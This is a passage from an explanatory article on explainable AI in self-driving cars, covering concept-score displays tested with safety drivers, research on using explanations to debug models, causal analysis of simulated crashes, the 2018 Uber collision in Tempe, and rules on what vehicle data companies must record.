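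Kenny and colleagues interviewed four safety drivers and one engineer. That is enough people to learn how professionals might use the display, but too few to estimate how many would benefit.

No study in the programme measured whether anyone took over sooner or more safely. MIT News suggests, reasonably, that a driver who knew about the cyclist fault could slow down or switch to manual driving earlier in similar situations. A test of this would record when the driver braked, how close the car came to the cyclist and how long the driver looked at the screen, with the display on and off.

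The track drives suggest a different use for the display. The car stopped repeatedly for the cyclist and more than once at the cone, so the driver had several chances to compare the display with the road. Drivers can learn from such comparisons between events, even while parked, without having to read a percentage in the second before a collision. A replay after the drive might teach the same lesson without the distraction, but nobody has compared it with the live display.

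According to The Rundown AI's summary, the team's project page acknowledges several of these limits: the tests covered few scenarios, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a production interface must avoid distracting people. The cyclist case supports the reply by Kenny and colleagues that a poorly classified concept can reveal a weakness in the planner, because this planner did have one. But anyone who checked the configuration would already have known about that weakness, so the case doesn't show that a driver can tell a planner's blind spot from a classifier's error.

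Eoin Kenny and Julie Shah, the MIT professor who is the paper's other senior author, emphasized the display's use in development more than its use while driving. Kenny told MIT News that real-time data "lets you test the system during deployment" and could go to an engineer afterwards. The evidence fits this use better, since an engineer can treat a reading as a hypothesis and check it before acting, while a driver approaching a cyclist has to act before checking it.

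### The claim to be first

Kenny and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to show that explainable deep learning in a self-driving car can be understandable and useful in a realistic deployment. They say that in earlier on-road studies, a human driver imitated the automated vehicle. The Wizard-of-Oz study by Kim's team fits that description.

Other researchers had already used displays in real self-driving vehicles outside the simulator. The Karlsruhe team showed passengers a shuttle's laser-scanner data in ordinary traffic, a more realistic setting than a closed course. Its report appeared in 2026, so the 2024 preprint could not have cited it. But those displays showed what the shuttle sensed and how it was moving, not why its planner chose a path, and the passengers had no driving to supervise. NVIDIA has also driven Alpamayo-R1 on urban roads while it generated written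 reasons, so CW-Net isn't the only driving network to have produced explanations on a real road. Those drives tested the model and its speed, not whether the reasons helped a person.

The claim holds up in a narrower form. Among the studies described here, CW-Net's is the only one in which a safety driver supervised a real car while reading explanations drawn from its working planner, and researchers then looked for the actual cause of the car's behaviour. "Realistic deployment" overstates a test on a closed course with an engineer and a researcher in the car. Tomov's heading for this part of the work, "From the Lab to the Las Vegas Strip", overstates it further, because a person was driving the car on the public roads.

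## Explanations as a tool for finding and fixing faults

Knowing why a planner made one bad choice doesn't repair it. Before a car stops braking for vehicles that aren't there, an engineer has to work through a loop of about six steps:

1. Notice the fault. A safety driver reports an odd stop, or a program that searches the logs finds hard braking on an empty road.
2. Locate the module. The fault could be in perception, localisation, the planner or a layer that acts after the planner.
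3. Form a hypothesis, for example that the planner treats the shadow of a fence as a stopped vehicle.
4. Test it by removing the shadow from the recording and running the planner again.
5. Repair the fault by correcting labels, adding an input, retraining the network or changing a rule.
6. Check for new faults on thousands of other recordings, because a planner that no longer stops for shadows may also stop for fewer vehicles.

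An explanation can save time mainly at steps 2 and 3, and may also help with step 1. If a display shows a stopped vehicle on an empty road while the car drives on normally, an engineer can learn of the fault before it causes a stop. The last three steps need a simulator and a library of recordings, with or without an explanation.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fault takes ten working days to fix: one to notice it, two to locate it, one to form a hypothesis, one to test it, three to repair the fault and two to check the repair. An explanation that halved the time spent locating the fault and forming a hypothesis would save a day and a half. The saving would be far greater for a company whose engineers spend weeks hunting for causes, and barely noticeable for one that waits weeks for each retraining.

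Wrong explanations also cost time. If a proportion *p* of explanations are right, a right one saves *a* hours and a wrong one wastes *b* hours, then explanations save time overall only if

*p* · *a* > (1 − *p*) · *b*

With *p* = 0.2, a right lead has to save more than four times as much time as a wrong one wastes. Following leads may still be worthwhile for an engineer who can dismiss a wrong one by rerunning a single recording.

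### The fault that no concept could name

Kenny and colleagues left one puzzling event, a case of phantom braking, out of their CW-Net results. They traced it to the generator that proposes candidate paths.

Concept scores cannot directly reveal a fault in the generator, because it runs before the paths are scored, but they could still have helped an engineer find the fault by elimination. If the scores for every path look reasonable and the car brakes anyway, she has reason to check the list of paths. This requires the scores for the rejected paths too, but the dashboard shows only those for the chosen path.

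This may be the most interesting of the four situations for an engineer, because the investigation led to a particular module, but it also has the least published evidence. Kenny and colleagues say that establishing CW-Net's value for debugging would need long validation, which they consider outside their paper's scope. They did not measure how long the diagnosis took or how long it would have taken without the concepts.

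In Motional's own, less cautious account, Tomov writes that the explanation helped researchers "ultimately resolve" the phantom stop near the traffic cone, but he doesn't describe the repair, how long it took or whether the planner developed other faults afterwards. MIT News says only that the cyclist finding "could" help engineers fix the model.

Nobody appears to have timed engineers repairing a self-driving planner with and without explanations. The closest measurement comes from a 2011 study of ordinary software, in which Chris Parnin and Alessandro Orso had 34 graduate students debug a Tetris game and a more complicated library for reading XML files. The study tested a tool that ranked lines of code by their estimated likelihood of containing the fault. The stronger programmers fixed the Tetris game faster with the tool, but it brought no clear benefit on the harder program.

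Like a concept score, a ranked list of lines points to a place without identifying what is wrong there. The result suggests that such pointers may help least with the faults that take longest to find. It is only tentative evidence about neural networks, because nobody can read a suspicious parameter the way a programmer can read a suspicious line of code.

### Planted bugs

Researchers can test whether explanations reveal a fault only if they know where the fault is, so they introduce one deliberately. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in networks that classify pictures of animals. In one version, they pasted every bird in the training pictures onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy. In other versions, they gave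 some training pictures the wrong labels, scrambled some of the network's parameters, or showed the network breeds it had never been trained on.

Heat maps revealed the background fault, at least when a computer compared them with an ideal map of the background. They were poor at revealing wrong labels, because a network trained on a picture with the wrong label produced a similar heat map for that picture to a network trained with the correct label.

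The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells such networks. Participants saw pictures, the network's answers and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The median ratings with the three types of heat map were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network; 2, 2 and 3 for the one that relied on backgrounds; and 1, 2 and 1 for the one trained on wrong labels.

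People were most certain about a fault that the heat maps didn't show. When asked for their reasons, they said that one network gave dogs the wrong breed names. They were unsure about the network that relied on backgrounds, although most saw that its heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture.

Adebayo and colleagues point out that this may depend on the task, because people can often see that a breed name is wrong. Driving is similar, since an engineer knows without any explanation that a stop on an empty road is wrong. Faults that come from relying on the background are harder to notice, because a planner can drive well for the wrong reason until the scenery changes.

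Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at such hidden cues in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate a child's age group from X-rays of the hand. They stamped a hospital tag on every X-ray from the youngest group, so that the network could rely on the tag and ignore the bones. They also tried stripes and a blurred background as cues. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into the wrong group.

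The heat maps highlighted the tag when a faulty network used it, but they also tended to highlight it when a sound network ignored it. The four types of heat map scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty network and 0.46 to 0.61 for the sound one, where 1 means a perfect match with a map of the tag alone. An engineer who saw only the sound network's heat maps could easily waste time trying to remove a dependence that didn't exist.

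The team also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a network's answer responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, and it gave few false alarms. It missed the blur even when someone tested for it. When the tag was not among the concepts tested, the results for the faulty networks looked like those for the sound ones.

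CW-Net also has a fixed list of concepts. If its planner had learned to slow down on wet tarmac, no score would be labelled "wet tarmac". But in the full version of CW-Net, any cue that affects the choice between paths has to pass through some concept's score, so an engineer might notice that the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" goes up whenever it rains. TCAV only analyses a network from outside, and the network can use a cue that doesn't affect the results for any of the tested concepts.

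Finally, 200 people rated networks that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group that the network might rely on irrelevant cues and did not warn the other. The table gives the median recommendation, where 5 means the person would "definitely" recommend the network.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
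|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had no warning, and that only concept scores worked for people who had one. Judging by the ratings, explanations did slightly better than that. People who had no warning rated the faulty network as highly as the sound one when they saw no explanation, but a point lower, at 3, when they saw heat maps or concept scores. A rating of 3 isn't low enough to reject a product, but it might be enough to make an engineer investigate.

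The warning seems to have made people more suspicious but no better at telling the faulty network from the sound one. With concept scores, it lowered the faulty network's rating from 3 to 2 and the sound network's from 4 to 3, so the gap stayed the same.

Neither experiment shows how often people found the planted fault, because someone who rated a network 2 may have disliked it for another reason. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* and its successor also asked participants to judge a whole network, whereas an engineer usually starts from one bad event and can run further tests. According to *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021), it is still hard to measure how much explanations help with debugging, and results from current tests might not carry over to real conditions. The paper proposes a shared set of planted faults that researchers could use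 to compare methods.

### A procedure for looking

People may find more faults if they follow a routine when they study explanations. The Oregon State University group behind the strategy game with reward bars, including Jonathan Dodge, Andrew Anderson and Margaret Burnett, borrowed one from the military. In an after-action review, soldiers compare what should have happened with what happened, work out why the two differed, and write down what to change.

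The group's version, AAR/AI, which Dodge and colleagues described in 2021, applies this to a software agent. A person states what the agent is supposed to do, observes what it does, and then uses the explanation to work out why. Participants in early studies said the method helped them organise their thoughts. When the explanation showed the agent's predictions, participants could compare them with what happened next in the game and catch the wrong ones.

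In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Roli Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested the review routine with people who knew the type of game well. Those who followed the routine found significantly more of the agent's faults than those who examined the agent without it, and a larger share of the faults they reported were real. On average, they were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault.

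That effect is much bigger than most of the explanation experiments have found. A ratio can make an effect look larger than it is, since a rise from 2% to 12% is also sixfold, and the participants were studying a game in which they had nothing to fix. But the result fits the X-ray and dog experiments. People who look at an explanation with no expectation in mind have nothing to compare it with.

Motional's safety drivers did something similar without writing it down. They expected the car to drive on once the cone was gone, but it stopped again. Recording such expectations would take a test team little effort. Before each run, the driver would note what the car should do and which concepts should be high, and afterwards the engineer would look at every mismatch.

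Studies of machine-learning practitioners give less reason for confidence in explanations alone. In 2020 Umang Bhatt and colleagues published interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Engineers used most of the explanation methods there to debug models, and few of the methods reached the people affected by the models' decisions. In the same year, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

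Nari Johnson and colleagues (2023) examined step 3 of the loop on its own. They gave 15 people 40 groups of pictures on which an object-detection model seemed to do badly, and asked what each group had in common. The groups came from two algorithms that search for such weaknesses. They were somewhat more useful than groups from a simple baseline, but people still struggled to form a good hypothesis from them.

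Practitioners may therefore need as much help interpreting an explanation as obtaining one. None of these studies followed an engineer from an odd event to a working repair. Sadeghi and colleagues define debugging as tracing an error or changing the system to fix it, and most of the experiments cover only tracing.

### Removing obstacles until the crash goes away

Engineers can also search for the cause of a failure without looking inside the network. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that needs only a simulator in which the engineer can remove objects and let the car drive again.

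In one example, a neural network steers a simulated car along a track with obstacles, and the car crashes into one of them. Let *V* be the set of all the obstacles. For any subset *S* of *V*, let *O*(*S*) = 1 if the same crash happens when only the obstacles in *S* are on the track, and 0 otherwise.

- *S* is a sufficient explanation if *O*(*S*) = 1 and no smaller set within *S* also gives 1. These obstacles are enough to reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track.
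- *N* is a necessary explanation if *O*(*V* without *N*) = 0 and no smaller set within *N* also gives 0. Removing these obstacles from the full scene prevents the crash.

In the example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation, but so are 1, 5 and 6. An engineer who knew only about the first set might remove obstacle 3 and find that the car still crashes, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing 1 and 3 together prevents the crash, so they form a necessary explanation, though those two alone wouldn't cause it.

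An engineer can't work out one kind of explanation from the other. Removing obstacle 5 may not work even though it is in both of the known sufficient sets, because there may be a third set without it. The engineer can find out only by running a simulation.

The two kinds of explanation suit different steps of the loop. A sufficient explanation, which Elimelech and colleagues introduced in earlier work, helps an engineer produce more examples of a rare crash by keeping the few obstacles it identifies and varying everything else. She can use the examples to test a hypothesis and later to check the repair. A necessary explanation shows the smallest change to the scene that would have prevented the crash.

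With 19 obstacles there are more than half a million possible sets, so the method has to search selectively:

1. Simulate the crash and list the obstacles that the car observed and that an engineer could move.
2. Remove 50 random combinations of them, one combination at a time, and run the simulation again after each.
3. Keep the combinations whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any that contain a smaller successful one.
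4. Give each obstacle a "degree of responsibility" of 1 divided by the size of the smallest successful combination it belongs to. If removing 1 and 3 is the smallest success for both, each gets ½.
5. Remove obstacles in order of responsibility, highest first, until the outcome changes.
6. Try smaller sets among the removed obstacles, and drop any that weren't needed.

The random trials affect only the order of the search. A poor ranking makes it slower, but the search still finds a set whose removal changes the outcome, if one exists. In the experiments, the researchers did not remove the obstacle the car had hit, because removing it would be a trivial answer.

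Yaacov and colleagues tried the method on 1,500 simulated crashes, 100 on each of 15 types of track in two simulators. They compared it with an exhaustive search that tries single obstacles, then pairs, then threes. Their method needed fewer simulated drives at every setting, but the difference varied widely. It took 52 drives instead of 161 on one track with 15 obstacles, and 324 instead of 340 on a curved track with 19 obstacles in the more realistic simulator.

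The hardest setting needed 2,305 drives. At the speed reported for that track, a server would take about an hour to run them. A company's full simulator is likely to be much slower. If each drive took 30 seconds, one machine would need about 19 hours. That is acceptable for investigating a serious crash, but a long time to spend on every odd stop.

The researchers also used necessary explanations to find small changes to a scene that would avoid the failure, such as moving an obstacle slightly. They compared this approach with random changes and with DeCaF, a method that learns from earlier passing and failing drives. The table shows how often each method succeeded within 100 drives in the more realistic simulator, MetaDrive, averaged over scenes with 15 to 19 obstacles.

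| Track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 87% | 59% | 74% |
| Straight | 74% | 27% | 38% |
| Mixed | 80% | 54% | 60% |

In the simpler simulator, random changes succeeded every time, so the method couldn't improve on their success rate. But it usually found changes closer to the original scene, which makes them easier for an engineer to interpret.

Under this definition, the outcome can change without the car becoming safer. The outcome counts as changed if the car no longer has the same crash, and the researchers classify crashes by which obstacle the car hits. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 could in principle send the car into obstacle 4 and still count as a change. An engineer should therefore check whether the car finishes the drive or fails somewhere else.

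The method also explains the failure only in terms of the scene. It can show that the car crashes when obstacles 1 and 5 are both present, but not whether perception missed one of them or the controller steered badly around it, so step 2 of the loop is still undone. Engineers can't control which obstacles a car meets, so they still have to turn the explanation into a change in the software.

A logical next experiment would be to combine Yaacov and colleagues' search method with CW-Net. When the Motional car stopped again after the researchers removed the cone, they had no list of other objects to try removing. A search over the other objects in a simulated copy of the scene could have found which ones raised the score for "approaching stopped vehicle". Yaacov and colleagues did not test their method with engineers, so it is still unknown whether such results would help people find faults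 faster.

### The collision in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in November 2019. The board used the car's detailed logs to reconstruct how the software had classified her from one moment to the next.

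| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere, as a stationary object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane, or nowhere after each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
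| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian when the car was still more than 100 metres away. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and started tracking her as a new object. Without those positions it could not calculate her direction, so it treated her as stationary. The classification changed too often for the software to detect that she was walking across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

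At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking by one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The car began to slow and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down at a phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit her at 39 mph.

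The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Several faults thus had to coincide, and a live explanation would have exposed only some of them:

| Fault | Would a live display have shown it? | What established it |
|---|---|---|
| The classification kept changing | Yes, to someone watching the screen | Logs |
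| Each change erased her earlier positions | No, since each label by itself looked normal | Logs and knowledge of the software |
| The software had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk | No | The software's design |
| The software held back hard braking for a second | Only if a designer had included it, and too late to help | Logs and the software's design |
| Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking | A fixed notice would have been enough | The car's configuration |
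| The operator was looking at a phone | No | A camera in the cabin |

The operator wasn't watching the road and had no more reason to watch a live display, even though the flickering label is the strongest argument for having one. An alert triggered by repeated label changes might have got her attention up to four seconds before the impact. But it would also have gone off for many harmless objects, and operators would have learned to ignore it.

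The label may have been more useful on earlier days. The fault had probably appeared before that night, because any object that is hard to classify could trigger it. An engineer could have searched the logs for objects that changed class several times and then checked what the software predicted for them. The engineer would have had to suspect that changes of label matter, but would not have needed an explanation network. A second person in the car might have raised that suspicion, but Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one in late 2017.

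A CW-Net display would have had its own difficulty here, because for most of the approach the planner's input represented Herzberg as an object that was either standing still or moving along another lane. A low danger score would have accurately reflected that input but would not have helped her.

The investigation also shows how later steps of the loop depend on recorded data. Volvo simulated the collision with its own emergency braking switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and removed the one-second delay. When Uber ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash, the software detected her 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking half a second later.

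Those reruns are good evidence that the repair works for this collision, but they don't show what else it changed. Uber had added the delay to prevent unnecessary hard braking, so removing it could bring back the kind of phantom stop that often starts a debugging loop. Ruling that out would require tests on many ordinary drives.

### What the law requires companies to keep

Uber had recorded far more than the law required. Current rules mostly require a record of what an automated system did, and require little information about why its planner chose a path.

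UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways. These cars must record when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, when it starts an emergency manoeuvre and when it detects a collision. In Tempe, such a record would have shown that the system was on until the last instant, but not the changes in how it labelled the pedestrian.

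New cars in the EU also need an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar signals around a crash. Separate EU rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to report safety-related occurrences to the authorities. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, in areas such as credit and employment. It leaves cars largely to vehicle approval law, so a passenger can't use it to demand an explanation of why the car stopped.

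Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further on investigation by providing for inspectors who can examine incidents and require information from companies. Like the NTSB, they aim to reduce future harm rather than assign blame. The Act leaves the details of what companies must record and share to later regulations, and the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

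After a crash, investigators can test an explanation by removing an object from the recorded scene and running the planner again. To do this, they need the complete sensor recording, the exact software version and its configuration on the day, not just a list of events. If the company showed its driver live explanations, they also need a copy of what was on the screen.
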